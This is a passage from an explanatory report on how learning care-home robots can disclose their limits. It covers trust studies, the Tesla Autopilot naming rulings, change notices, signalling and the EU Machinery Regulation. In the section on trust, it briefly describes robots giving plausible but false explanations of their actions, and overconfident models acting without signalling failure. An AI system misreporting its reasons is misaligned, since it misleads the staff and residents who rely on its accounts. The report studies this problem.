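- no example predictions
- two examples in which the system was confident
- two examples in which it was unconfident
- one example of each
- one example of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction

People who saw the demonstration of this weakness trusted the predictions more than people who saw no examples (73 versus 67), although a warning might be expected to make people more cautious. Candour may raise trust, or people may have felt better informed. But the two groups differed in the examples they saw as well as in the warning. The fairest test of the warning compares the last two introductions, which had the same kinds of examples, and the researchers found no reliable difference in trust between them.

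Higher trust can still be an improvement if it is closer to the system's real performance. Ventura and colleagues therefore measured calibration, the gap between a person's trust rating and the system's performance, using six measures of performance. For trust in individual predictions, calibration differed reliably between the warning group and the group without examples on three of the six measures.

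The predictions that people happened to see seemed to matter far more than the introduction. They explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, on average, and the introduction added about 3%. Part of this difference may come from how calibration is calculated. If two people give every prediction a trust rating of 70, but one sees predictions that are right 70% of the time and the other sees predictions that are right 90% of the time, their calibration gaps are 0 and 20, even though neither has noticed how accurate the predictions are. The predictions explained about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction about 5%.

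Participants didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but the researchers never told them which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. A care-home resident does get feedback, because they can see where the robot stops. The study is therefore stronger evidence about introductions than about experience, and its findings on introductions are discouraging. Participants were paid and had to answer questions about the task correctly before they could start, and nearly all passed the attention checks. None of this applies to a visitor to the care home, so a card by the door will probably have less effect than the researchers' introductions did.

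### When the name contradicts the small print

More people will hear a product's name than will read its limits. Tesla sells driver-assistance software that requires the driver to supervise the car. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the company's marketing from May 2021 used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV, which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, accused Tesla of misleading advertising.

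At a hearing in June 2024, Tesla's lawyers pointed to the company's many disclosures that drivers must supervise the cars. As Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports, they also argued that "capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do after future software updates. Buyers of any machine that changes after delivery need to know what it does now and what it may do later. A name that doesn't separate the two can lead people to rely on abilities the machine doesn't yet have and may never gain.

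In December 2025 the California DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" were misleading and broke state law. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV did not suspend the manufacturing licence, and it gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla had already changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and avoided the suspension, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

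Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling. In a complaint dated 13 February 2026, it argued that the DMV had never proved that the names misled consumers, as Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) quotes Tesla's argument that buyers saw "clear and repeated statements" that the features don't make a car autonomous. The DMV said it would defend the decision, according to EVXL's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over FSD Branding* (2026).

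The name has since changed in Europe but not in the United States. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reports that the software became "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe in October 2026, after Germany called the old name misleading. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that in the same month, in a separate case, a federal appeals court ruled that Californian customers could not sue Tesla as a class because nothing proved that they had all seen the same statement on its website. The drivers have asked the full court to consider the question, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

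Tesla has a point about evidence, since a ruling that a name is misleading doesn't establish how many drivers it misled. But the appeals court reasoned that nobody can assume every buyer saw a claim on the website, and the same applies to the warnings, which counts against relying on disclaimers. A care-home robot called "SafeServe" would have the same problem, because residents would hear the name every day and might read the card once.

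### Manuals, labels and first sessions

People who never open the manual still see the label. But the label doesn't change when the robot does, so it should state the robot's limits and leave out its habits. The robot's current habits belong on a dated sheet or a screen that somebody can update. The manual can hold the rest, such as the trial results and the list of conditions, for the few people who need them.

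People also learn a machine's limits by using it, but they learn only from the failures that happen to occur. Pagliarani and colleagues, citing a 2023 article by Mica Endsley, write that drivers of partly automated cars discover what the system can and can't do by watching it fail on their first few drives. A driver whose first week is sunny won't learn how the system handles snow. With a breach rate of 2 in 10,000, care-home staff could easily go a month without seeing a breach, and may stop watching as a result.

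Pagliarani and colleagues propose planning this experience in advance. In what they call capability onboarding, people see the robot's limits in a structured first session before they use it unsupervised. An instructor might have the drinks robot drive towards a volunteer at full speed and stop. The instructor could then roll a padded dummy towards the robot to show that it can't back away fast enough, and hide the dummy under a duvet to show what the cameras may miss.

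In the session, the instructor has to show the robot at its limit by setting it to stop half a metre away, the closest it could ever learn to come. A new robot stops a metre away, so a demonstration with factory settings would teach everybody the wrong distance.

To find out whether the session worked, the instructor can ask people before and after it to mark on the floor where they think the robot could stop. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend reporting overestimates and underestimates separately because their consequences differ. If the limit is 50 centimetres, somebody who marks 80 expects 30 centimetres more room than the robot guarantees and may leave a foot in the way. Somebody who marks 20 will stand further back than necessary and may go without tea. Averaging the two marks would give 50 and hide both errors.

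People's behaviour is also worth recording. Pagliarani and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants carried out odd, sometimes irreversible requests from a visibly faulty home robot, even though they rated it as less reliable. They also cite a caregiving study in which one brief encounter with a soft gripper significantly raised people's trust in robots. A pleasant first session could also raise trust without teaching users the robot's limits.

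Capability onboarding is still a proposal, and it can't reach everyone. Visitors come once, agency staff arrive at short notice, and a resident with dementia may forget the session by evening. Onboarding suits permanent staff best, and they can then look out for the others.

### When a change needs a notice

Even a good first session goes out of date when the robot learns something new. Somebody then has to update its users, but not about every change. If staff correct the robot five times a day and each correction produces a notice, they will receive 1,825 notices a year and soon stop reading them.

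A change requires a new notice if somebody who relied on the previous notice would now make a worse decision, regardless of how much the software changed. A new model with millions of different parameters may need only a log entry if the robot moves as before. Changing one number from 0.5 to 0.4, however, could put somebody at risk of a knee injury.

| Change | Suitable notice |
|---|---|
| An update lowers the minimum distance from 50 to 40 centimetres | To everybody, before it takes effect, with a new card and label |
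| An update makes the robot react 0.1 seconds later, so that it needs 21 centimetres more room to stop | To the manager, before it takes effect |
| Corrections bring the usual stopping distance down from a metre to half a metre | To staff on every shift, and to residents who may startle |
| The robot learns a quieter route to the lounge | In a monthly summary |
| The controller retunes itself for a heavier tray, within the stated force limit | In a log |

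How soon users need to be told also depends on the direction of the change. If the robot learns to stop farther away than people expect, the news can wait for the monthly summary, because Mrs Hall may be annoyed but the old belief puts nobody in danger. If it learns to stop nearer, users need to be told sooner, because someone relying on the old distance could be hurt.

Gradual changes need particular care. Suppose that the stopping distance shrinks by 5 centimetres a week, and that the manufacturer sends a notice whenever it has changed by 20 centimetres or more. If the software compares each week with the week before, it never sends one, although after ten weeks the distance has halved from a metre to half a metre. The software should instead compare the current distance with the one in the last notice:

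|d_now − d_told| ≥ 20 centimetres

With this rule, staff hear about the change after four weeks and again after eight. The same comparison works for speeds, routes and delivery times, each with its own threshold.

The notice itself can be short:

> From Monday, the robot may stop half a metre from residents in every room. Until now it has usually stopped a metre away. Please move walking frames and footstools out of that space. The half-metre limit has not changed. To restore the old distance for a resident, speak to the manager.

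The notice includes the line about the limit because readers might otherwise conclude that the promised limit has changed along with the robot's usual behaviour. An update that did change the limit would need a different notice, showing the old and new figures side by side.

Having staff tap "I have read this" would not show that they had read it. Ventura and colleagues required participants to answer questions correctly before they could continue. Staff on each shift could similarly have to answer a question on the robot's screen about how close it may now stop. A single question about an important change is a small burden, but staff would soon start tapping through a daily quiz without paying attention.

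A notice is most useful before the change it describes, so the change has to wait until people have read it. An update can easily wait, but a correction is harder to delay when Mrs Hall is waiting for her tea. The robot could apply the correction immediately in room 12, where the care worker is watching, and elsewhere only after the next shift has read about it.

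## How a robot can show its limits while it works

A visitor who shares a corridor with a robot and has read none of the notices can only go by its movements, lights, voice and anything it projects onto the floor. The robot can use these to show where it may go next, what it can't do, and when it is unsure.

A robot that shows its planned path has not disclosed a limit, because the plan can change. Suppose the care-home robot projects an arrow that curves to the left of an armchair, and a visitor to the right of the chair concludes that she is out of its way. Then somebody leaves a walking frame on the left, and the robot goes right instead. It keeps to its speed limit and stays half a metre from her, as promised, but the arrow has misled her.

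To show a limit, the robot would have to mark everywhere it could go. A robot limited to 0.5 metres per second can travel at most a metre in two seconds, so a patch of light reaching a metre beyond its body on every side would cover everywhere it could go in that time. The patch would still be right after a year of corrections, as long as the software draws it from the fixed speed limit and not from the policy's current plan. But it would not show which way the robot is heading. A robot could project both a faint patch for the limit and a bright arrow for its heading, though people would have to learn the difference.

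### Zones and paths

In *AR-based interaction for safe human-robot collaborative manufacturing*, Hietanen, Latokartano and colleagues (2019) tested a zone that the robot also enforced. A depth camera monitored a workbench, and the robot arm halted if anything entered the danger zone around it. The zone moved with the arm and expanded to include known objects the arm carried. Twenty students assembled part of a diesel engine with the zone projected onto the bench, with it shown as a virtual fence in a headset, and with no display.

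When asked whether the job had a low risk of accident, the students gave the projector 4.7 out of 5, no display 4.6 and the headset 3.7. They complained that the headset was heavy, had a narrow view and made virtual objects seem closer than they were. Assembly was 21–24% faster with the displays, but this may be because students working without one had to stay four metres away whenever the robot moved.

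People's sense of safety is also weak evidence that a robot is safe. *Virtual Barriers in Augmented Reality for Safe and Effective Human-Robot Cooperation* (2021) compared virtual barriers shown in a headset with a flat display that offered no protection from collisions. The 13 participants felt nearly as safe with the flat display. The paper suggests they were unaware of the danger, since six of them had little experience with robots and the arm was white, rounded and slow. A care-home robot will probably look friendly too, so the people around it may also miss the danger.

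People's behaviour is more informative. *Projecting Robot Navigation Paths* (2021) cites an experiment in which a projection on a shared floor encouraged people to choose a safer route.

A display meant to free people's attention can also distract them. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, had 30 people walk between tables in a cluttered room while a robot dog went ahead to identify the tables where they had work to do. Half saw the robot's position and planned path overlaid on the room through a headset, and the others saw the same information on a phone. The researchers paused the task three times to ask participants what was going on.

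The headset helped people locate the robot. On one question, 13 of 15 people with the headset knew where it was, against 7 of 15 with the phone. But the headset group was no better at predicting what the robot would do, or at noticing a toy car, an overhead obstacle and a passer-by. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the map less but spent the time saved looking at the other virtual graphics, which may explain this result. Both groups could see the planned path, so the study compared two ways of showing it and did not test whether showing it helps.

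### Signalling through movement

A robot can show its plan without a display by exaggerating its movements. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people walked up and down a hallway while a robot repeatedly came the other way. The study compared five ways for the robot to move. The table shows how long before their closest approach the person and robot had settled on a comfortable gap, and how competent people found the robot on a nine-point scale.

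| What the robot's movement emphasised | Gap settled | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| The side on which the two were starting to pass | 1.63 s before | 5.75 |
| A passing side that it updated as the person moved | 1.16 s before | 5.66 |
| A passing side that it chose once | 1.22 s before | 5.05 |
| Nothing, only avoiding a collision | 0.28 s before | 5.05 |
| Its destination | 0.08 s before | 4.62 |

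Showing the destination was no better than showing nothing, presumably because both ends of a hallway are obvious and the person needs to know which side to take. The two methods that people rated most competent both adapted to the walker during the encounter. The most useful signals of intention could therefore change, so people should not treat them as limits.

Goyal and colleagues then repeated three of the conditions with 45 new people, who listened to a recording and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked. People still moved more smoothly when the robot signalled its side, although the difference was statistically reliable for only one of the two signalling methods. Their ratings of the robots did not differ. The smoother movement is encouraging for a care home, where a nurse carrying linen may respond to a robot's movement without thinking much about it.

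Words are clearer than movements or lights if people can hear or read them. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026), 210 people watched short videos of a robot dog online and predicted what it would do next. They were right 14% of the time when the robot gave no signal, 44% with body movements such as leaning, 58% with lights, 82% with spoken phrases and 88% with written ones. Combining signals did not improve on the best single ones.

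The videos probably made the text seem more effective than it would be in practice, because they showed the robot's display enlarged and in view. Cohen and colleagues note that noise, language and viewpoint can all stop words from getting through. In a care home, a resident in bed can't see the floor, another can't hear the robot, and a third may not remember what an orange light means. Headsets are unrealistic for nearly all residents. The robot therefore has to use several kinds of signal, even though adding a second one didn't help people who could already see and hear the first. It also has to keep its distance from people who don't notice any of the signals.

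### Showing what the robot can't do

A robot that fails to lift a heavy cup may stop with its gripper around the cup, and a bystander can't tell whether the robot is stuck, broken or waiting. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, designed movements that show what the robot is attempting and why it can't succeed. The gripper stays where it got stuck, while the elbow, shoulder and base imitate the movement the gripper would have made. For the cup, the robot raises its elbow, lowers it, and repeats this twice.

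Software chooses the movement by searching for one that is both large and in the right direction. In simplified form, it gives each body part a score of

distance moved × (cos θ)ᵏ

where θ is the angle between the part's movement and the movement that the gripper would have made. Suppose the elbow can rise 10 centimetres straight up or swing 25 centimetres at 60 degrees to the vertical. With k = 1, the scores are 10 and 12.5, so the robot makes a big sideways swing that looks nothing like lifting. With k = 3, they are 10 and about 3, and the elbow goes straight up.

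Kwon and colleagues showed videos of five such tasks to 120 people online. Half saw the new movements and half saw a robot repeat its failed action. With the new movements, 95% ranked the correct goal first, against 60% with the repeated failures. People who saw the new movements also identified the cause better and rated the robot as more trustworthy. But the method works only when something blocks the arm's movement. It can't show that the robot has failed to see a cup or doesn't know whose it is. It is also better for showing what a robot can't do than what it isn't allowed to do. For example, a robot that strained towards Mrs Hall to show that it isn't allowed to come closer would alarm her.

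Other limits are invisible because people assume that a robot senses what they do. The humanoid Pepper has eyes like a person's, but its camera covers only 54.4 degrees from side to side, whereas people see more than 180. At two metres, Pepper sees a strip about two metres wide. Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, had 41 people work with it on assembling a model aeroplane and judge which tools and parts it could see. Through a headset, they saw one of several markers of its field of view:

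- deeper eye sockets
- blocks beside the eyes
- blocks stretching from the eyes to the table
- blocks on the table, at the edges of the visible area

People were more accurate with any of the four markers than with none. They were most accurate with the blocks on the table, but took longer to interpret them. The blocks stretching from the eyes were the quickest to use, though Wang and colleagues warn that people who guess wrongly with them may be overconfident. Deeper eye sockets also worked fairly well, and a manufacturer could build them into the robot so nobody would need a headset.

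### Showing where failure is likely

Users would also benefit from knowing which situations a policy handles badly. Kwon and colleagues list earlier attempts to warn people before a failure, including text, displays of the robot's confidence, the timing of its movements, and actions chosen to reveal a weakness.

For the care home, the manufacturer could shade a floor plan by how often deliveries fail in each place. Places the robot rarely visits would be the hardest to shade. Ten deliveries to a bedroom without a failure are weak evidence that the room is safe, so the plan should mark it as unknown. After a change to the policy, the software should fade the old results until new deliveries replace them.

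A live warning can cover situations that no floor plan includes. *Knowing Their Limits* (Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute, 2026) describes PRISM, a monitor for humanoids that the institute developed with Siemens. Cutting a humanoid's power makes it collapse, so operators first bring it to a neutral standing position. Even that can be dangerous if the robot is on a slippery floor, holding something or close to people. The researchers used simulation to find such situations, and the monitor alerts the operator when the robot may be unable to stop safely. The researchers hope that robots will eventually use the monitor themselves to avoid these situations. The drinks robot can stop its wheels more easily, but it might need a similar warning for its arm, since it could drop the tea if its power is cut while it holds a cup over a table.

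### Asking when several actions are plausible

Two women are sitting in the lounge when a care worker tells the robot, "Take her the tea." A sensible robot would ask which woman the care worker means, but it would be tiresome if it also asked after "Take Mrs Hall the tea." *Robots That Ask For Help*, by Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), introduced KnowNo, which uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when to ask. The method works even if the robot's confidence is inaccurate, as long as somebody has checked that confidence against known answers.

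1. Before the robot starts work, people collect N practice requests and record the correct action for each.
2. For each request, a language model lists possible actions, adds "an option not listed here", and gives every option a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. The manufacturer chooses an acceptable error rate ε. The software ranks the N confidences that the model gave to the correct actions, from highest to lowest, and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold.
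4. At work, the robot keeps every option whose confidence reaches the threshold. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks.

Suppose that in nine practice requests, the model gave the correct actions confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.10. The manufacturer accepts an error rate of 20%. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth-highest confidence, 0.35. For "Take her the tea", the model gives a confidence of 0.50 to taking it to Mrs Hall, 0.38 to taking it to her neighbour, 0.07 to leaving it in the kitchen and 0.05 to something else. Two options reach the threshold, so the robot asks, "Mrs Hall or her neighbour?" If the care worker had named Mrs Hall and the model had given that option 0.92, the robot would have taken her the tea without asking.

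If the new request is of the same kind as the nine examples, the confidence of its correct action is equally likely to fall in any of ten places: above all nine confidences, between any two neighbours, or below all nine. Eight of these places are above the threshold, so the correct action has at least an 80% chance of being among the options the robot keeps. Nine examples are too few for the manufacturer to promise 95%, because the threshold would have to be the tenth-highest confidence. The robot would have to keep every option and ask every time. A 95% promise needs at least 19 examples, and Ren and colleagues used 400.

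In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, which it knew only in part. With a target success rate of 75%, it succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of them. When it never asked, it succeeded in 38%. In a second test in an office kitchen, the target was 85%. The robot chose a right plan 87% of the time but completed only about three-quarters of the tasks, because the arm sometimes failed to carry out a good plan. The guarantee covers the robot's choice of action and assumes that the arm can perform that action and that people answer the robot's questions correctly.

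Like a guarantee from trials, this one permits errors. With a 20% error rate, the correct action may be missing from the robot's shortlist in up to 20 of 100 requests. If the shortlist then contains a single wrong action, the robot carries it out without asking. That may be acceptable for choosing between biscuits, but not for choosing who gets a thickened drink. The manufacturer could set a lower error rate for risky requests, though the robot would then ask more questions about them.

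### Recognising that no action will work

KnowNo chooses among plans in words and takes it for granted that the robot can carry them out. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped that assumption. Their robot samples ten possible courses of action from its policy and predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes these outcomes in words and compares them with the instruction. "None of the above" is always an option. After conformal prediction, the robot can respond in three ways:

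- if one course of action remains, it acts
- if several options remain, it asks what the person meant
- if only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to guide its arm, and learns from the correction

Yuan and colleagues calibrated the system on 80 cases with a target of 85%. When instructions were ambiguous, asking raised success by 15 percentage points, or three trials in 20, over a similar system that never asked. When the robot was putting a cup in a bin, people had to guide it for about 6% of the time, compared with 10% when they decided for themselves when to step in.

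The comparison system failed partly because vision-language models are often overconfident. When every available action was bad, the model might still pick one. This is the most serious objection to relying on a robot's estimate of its own competence, because a robot that overestimates its competence gives no signal when people need one. Calibration reduces the problem but can't remove it. Staff should therefore not assume that a robot is working safely because it hasn't signalled a problem, and the safety filter has to work even when the robot is confident and wrong.

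### Why the guarantee weakens after a change

Conformal prediction works only if new requests resemble the practice ones and the robot responds to them as it did before. Learning can break the second condition. Suppose Mrs Hall drinks the most tea, and the robot learns from months of corrections that "her" usually means Mrs Hall. It now gives her a score of 0.80 and her neighbour 0.15. Only Mrs Hall reaches the old threshold of 0.35, so the robot stops asking and brings her the tea even when "her" means the neighbour.

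The robot's screen would not reveal the problem. The threshold is still 0.35 and the stated error rate is still 20%, although the real rate may have doubled. Staff would notice only that the robot asks fewer questions, and might well conclude that it had improved. A change in the home, such as a second Mrs Hall moving in, can have the same effect even if the robot has learned nothing.

The remedy is to calibrate again, as Yuan and colleagues do whenever their robot has learned from corrections. This takes time; Ren and colleagues needed about four hours to label 400 examples for tasks with several steps. A household could manage that for a monthly batch of corrections, but not every evening. The half-metre limit doesn't need recalibrating, because the filter doesn't depend on whom the robot identifies as "her".

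### Calls for help that nobody answers

General-purpose robot models make it harder to decide when to ask for help, because they produce long streams of small movements instead of a few plans in words. A grasp can drift off target without any single movement looking wrong. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small network to monitor the model's uncertainty about each part of a movement and request help when the pattern suggested a problem. They tested it with π0-FAST, another model in the π0 family, on a robot arm in a toy kitchen. One version learned from expert labels for every step, and another only from whether each attempt succeeded. They compared both with a single threshold set by conformal prediction.

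| Method | Needless calls per successful attempt | Share of steps with a call in failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 0.46 | 12% |
| Network trained on labelled steps | 0.71 | 47% |
| Network trained on outcomes | 0.12 | 11% |

The network trained on labelled steps reacted most strongly to failures, but it raised the most false alarms. If the care-home robot made 100 deliveries a day and five failed, this network would produce about 67 needless calls during the other 95. Even if it caught all five failures, only about one call in 14 would be for a delivery that was going wrong, and staff might well stop looking up. The network trained on outcomes would make about 11 needless calls, but it would give less warning of the failures.

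Better detectors and fewer interruptions would both help. A patch of light on the floor can stay on all day because nobody has to respond to it. The robot should ask a question aloud only when the answer would change what it does and a mistake would matter. Otherwise, it can put the tea back on its tray and wait. The home should also track how many of the robot's calls staff answer, because a robot whose calls go unanswered effectively has no way to get help.

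### Trust without understanding

A good signal should change what people know, and trust is a poor measure of whether it does. Cohen and colleagues found no significant differences in trust between signals, even though people's accuracy ranged from 14% to 88%. Leaning and other body movements tripled people's accuracy but slightly lowered their confidence. Trust fell only slightly when two signals contradicted each other, so people may keep trusting a robot whose lights and movements conflict.

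Explanations have a similar weakness, because they can be plausible without matching the robot's actual reasoning. Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed eight studies connected with robots that model what their users think. All eight tested people's reactions, but none checked whether the explanations matched the system's reasoning. Suppose the drinks robot announces that it is waiting for the corridor to clear when it has really stopped because of a dirty camera. A care worker who believes the announcement will wait too, instead of wiping the lens.

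*Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) presents a standard questionnaire for how transparent a robot seems, developed with 1,223 participants in English, German and Italian. Its 26 items cover how hard the robot is to read, how well it explains itself and how predictable it is. Researchers can use it to compare robots, which one-off questions don't allow, and could use it to check whether residents find a new light confusing. But it measures people's impressions, so a robot that gives a smooth but false explanation could score well. Angelopoulos and colleagues also warn that transparency can lead to too much trust or too much information.

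The manufacturer should therefore pair the questionnaire with a test that has right answers. It could stop the robot in the middle of a delivery, as Qu and colleagues did, and ask people where the robot might go in the next two seconds, whether it can see them and how close it could come. It should ask the same questions of people who have seen the robot with its display switched off. If both groups give the same answers but the group that saw the display trusts the robot more, the display has made people less careful without improving their understanding of the robot, and the manufacturer should change it or remove it.

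## What law and standards require

From 20 January 2027, most manufacturers that sell a learning robot in the European Union will have a legal duty to limit what it can do. The duty comes from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. The regulation never mentions robots, but its definition of machinery covers them unless a specific exclusion applies, as Mahler (2024) shows in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*.

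Annex III of the Regulation lists the safety requirements that a machine must meet before its manufacturer may put the CE mark on it. If an objective cannot be met with the current state of the art, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. Distributors may keep selling machines already placed on the market under the old directive, so a care home could buy a robot in spring 2027 that meets only the old rules.

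### The task and movement space

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III covers control systems. Part of it applies only to autonomous machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", such as a robot that learns from staff corrections. The control system must not make the robot perform actions beyond "its defined task and movement space". It must also be possible to correct the robot at any time to keep it safe.

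The Regulation's limits on a robot's task and space are close to a behavioural bound, because they apply whatever the robot has learned. But the Regulation doesn't settle who defines them. Mahler observes that users often decide what a robot does and where it goes, and that a software update or a new arm may require a larger space. He expects future standards to deal with this.

A wide definition would make the rule restrict almost nothing. If the manufacturer defines the task as "helping residents" and the space as "the whole building", the robot could lift somebody out of bed and still be within the definition. Defining the task as "carrying cups from the kitchen to marked tables" would rule out far more. The manufacturer has a reason to prefer the narrow definition, since it has to assess the hazards of everything the definition covers.

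It is also unclear whether half a metre around a person counts as an edge of the movement space, because it moves with the person. A more general rule in the same section probably covers it. Under that rule, the manufacturer must set the limits of the machine's safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules, even during learning, if the change could create a hazardous situation. In effect, this is an adaptation bound imposed by law. Stopping the drinks robot at half a metre is a safety function, so staff may teach the robot to stop at 60 centimetres instead of a metre, but their teaching may not lower the filter's own limit from half a metre to 30 centimetres.

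That rule covers changes by the machine and its operators, but not the manufacturer's own updates. For these, the test is whether the update is a "substantial modification", which is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that makes certain new protective measures necessary. Anyone who makes such a change in the course of business takes on the manufacturer's duties, as a contractor could by fitting a longer arm to the care home's robot. An update that the manufacturer planned from the start is not a substantial modification, however much it changes the robot's behaviour, but the original risk assessment should have covered it.

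### Foreseeing what the robot will learn

The risk assessment must include hazards from "an intended evolution" of the robot's behaviour that the manufacturer can foresee when it sells the robot. The effect of Mrs Hall's correction on the man in room 15 seems to be such a hazard, because a manufacturer whose robot applies corrections in every room can foresee that it will sometimes stop too close for somebody's comfort. The Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers to take account of psychological stress from interacting with a machine, which matters for a man who startles easily.

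Unintended learning, such as carrying cups low after an accidental push, is harder to classify. Read literally, the sentence about evolution doesn't cover it, because the manufacturer did not intend it. Other provisions probably do, because the manufacturer must consider misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour" and must prevent dangerous changes during learning.

A manufacturer that finds a hazard must first design it out as far as possible, then add protection against what is left, and only then inform users of the remaining risk. A warning about the robot's stopping distance can therefore supplement the safety filter but can't replace it. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to disclose a badly set limit and leave the care home to deal with it.

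### Next actions or limits

Section 1.1.6 of Annex III requires a self-evolving machine to communicate its planned actions to operators, including "what it is going to do and why". A robot that announces "I'm taking tea to room 12 because Mrs Hall asked for it" meets this requirement without disclosing any limit on its behaviour. The requirement also applies only "where relevant", as one of several ergonomic principles for reducing the operator's discomfort and stress.

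Limits are more likely to appear in the instructions for use, which must describe the intended use, the remaining risks and the precautions users should take. The list of required contents does not mention limits on adaptation. But the manager can't keep walking frames out of the robot's way unless she knows how close it may come, so the manufacturer arguably has to give her any figure on which such a precaution depends. This is an inference from general wording, and a manufacturer might try to meet the requirement with only "Keep the area around residents clear."

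The law defines an operator as anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine. A care worker who corrects the robot is clearly an operator, and a resident who orders tea from it may be one too. A visitor in the corridor is at most an "exposed person", meaning someone in a danger zone. The robot should respond "adequately and appropriately" to everyone, but it only has to explain its plans to operators. Mahler suggests that robots may eventually need to distinguish further roles, such as patient and family member.

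| Person | What the manufacturer must provide | Does this include the half-metre limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Instructions on use, remaining risks and precautions | Probably, if a precaution depends on it |
| Care worker | The same instructions, and the robot's planned actions where relevant | Only through the instructions |
| Visitor or sleeping resident | A safe design, suitable responses and any necessary warnings | Not expressly |

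The European Union (2023) also asks manufacturers to remember that consumers know less about machines than professionals do, including when a business uses the machine to serve them. This request appears in a recital, an introductory passage that explains a law but does not bind anyone. The request fits a care home well, but it doesn't entitle a resident to a card by the lounge door.

The instructions also describe the robot at a single point in time, because the Machinery Regulation defines them as information the manufacturer provides when the machine goes on the market or into service. They must stay online for the machine's expected lifetime, and for at least ten years, but no provision on instructions expressly requires a new edition when the robot learns something. The transparency standard IEEE 7001 has the same weakness. The Regulation does require the robot to be able to show at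 any time which software it needs to operate safely, but visitors can't work out from a version number where to stand.

Records of what happened inside the robot are even less accessible. The robot must be able to keep a log of safety software versions for five years and data on its safety-related decisions for one year. Both are kept only to prove compliance to an authority that asks for them. A family that wants to know why the robot hit their mother would have to use another law to get these records.

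The rule on advertising is more useful, since it prohibits sales literature from contradicting the instructions on health and safety. If the instructions include a warning that one correction can make the robot come closer to everybody, the slogan "Learns your preferences safely" is hard to defend.

### Independent checks on learning safety systems

Many manufacturers may assess their own machines, but those making products listed in Part A of Annex I must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to check such products. The list includes safety systems that have self-evolving behaviour and use machine learning. Gorenflos López (2025) explains in *Regulierte Intelligenz* that the notified body can examine the design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system or check a machine individually.

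When a machine has a built-in safety system that learns, a notified body has to assess only that system. The drinks robot's policy could therefore learn all year without an assessment, provided that a fixed filter and ordinary distance sensors keep people safe. If the robot relied on a person detector that kept learning, a notified body would have to assess the detector. This gives manufacturers a legal reason to choose fixed safety systems, which are also the easiest to verify.

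### Does a frozen network evolve?

Suppose the person detector is a neural network that the manufacturer trained before sale and then froze. Whether it needs an independent check under Part A depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the Regulation doesn't define.

On the narrow view, only systems that can still learn after sale are self-evolving. Metalltechnische Industrie's *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung* (2026), a presentation by an Austrian trade association, cites recital 55 and places fully trained AI outside the self-evolving categories. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) likewise excludes systems that can neither learn nor evolve. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, takes a broader view based on what a system is capable of. It notes that most machine-learning models stop changing once they are in use, so the choice between the two views affects most of them.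 It adds in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* that even a pre-trained model may count if it behaves adaptively during operation. Both sides have a financial interest, since manufacturers pay for assessments and certification companies sell them.

Recital 55 supports the narrow view less than its defenders suggest. To be exempt, software must be unable to learn or evolve, and it must also be programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen detector meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second is debatable because its behaviour comes from training examples. Gorenflos López, who works for the German machine builders' association VDMA, therefore sees many gradations between the two extremes.

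The wording of Annex I favours the narrow view, that a network frozen after training is not "self-evolving". The annex already requires a system to use "machine learning approaches", so "self-evolving" would add nothing if it covered every trained network. The law's purpose favours the broad view, that frozen networks also count. Mahler notes that recital 54 justifies the stricter rules partly by the opacity of such systems and their dependence on data, and a frozen network still has both.

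| Person detector | Narrow view | Broad view |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner with a fixed program | Not self-evolving | Not self-evolving |
| Neural network frozen before sale | Not self-evolving | Possibly self-evolving |
| Frozen network that the manufacturer replaces every month | Probably not self-evolving | Possibly self-evolving |
| Frozen network with a lasting memory of each resident | Probably self-evolving | Self-evolving |
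| Network that retrains itself in the care home | Self-evolving | Self-evolving |

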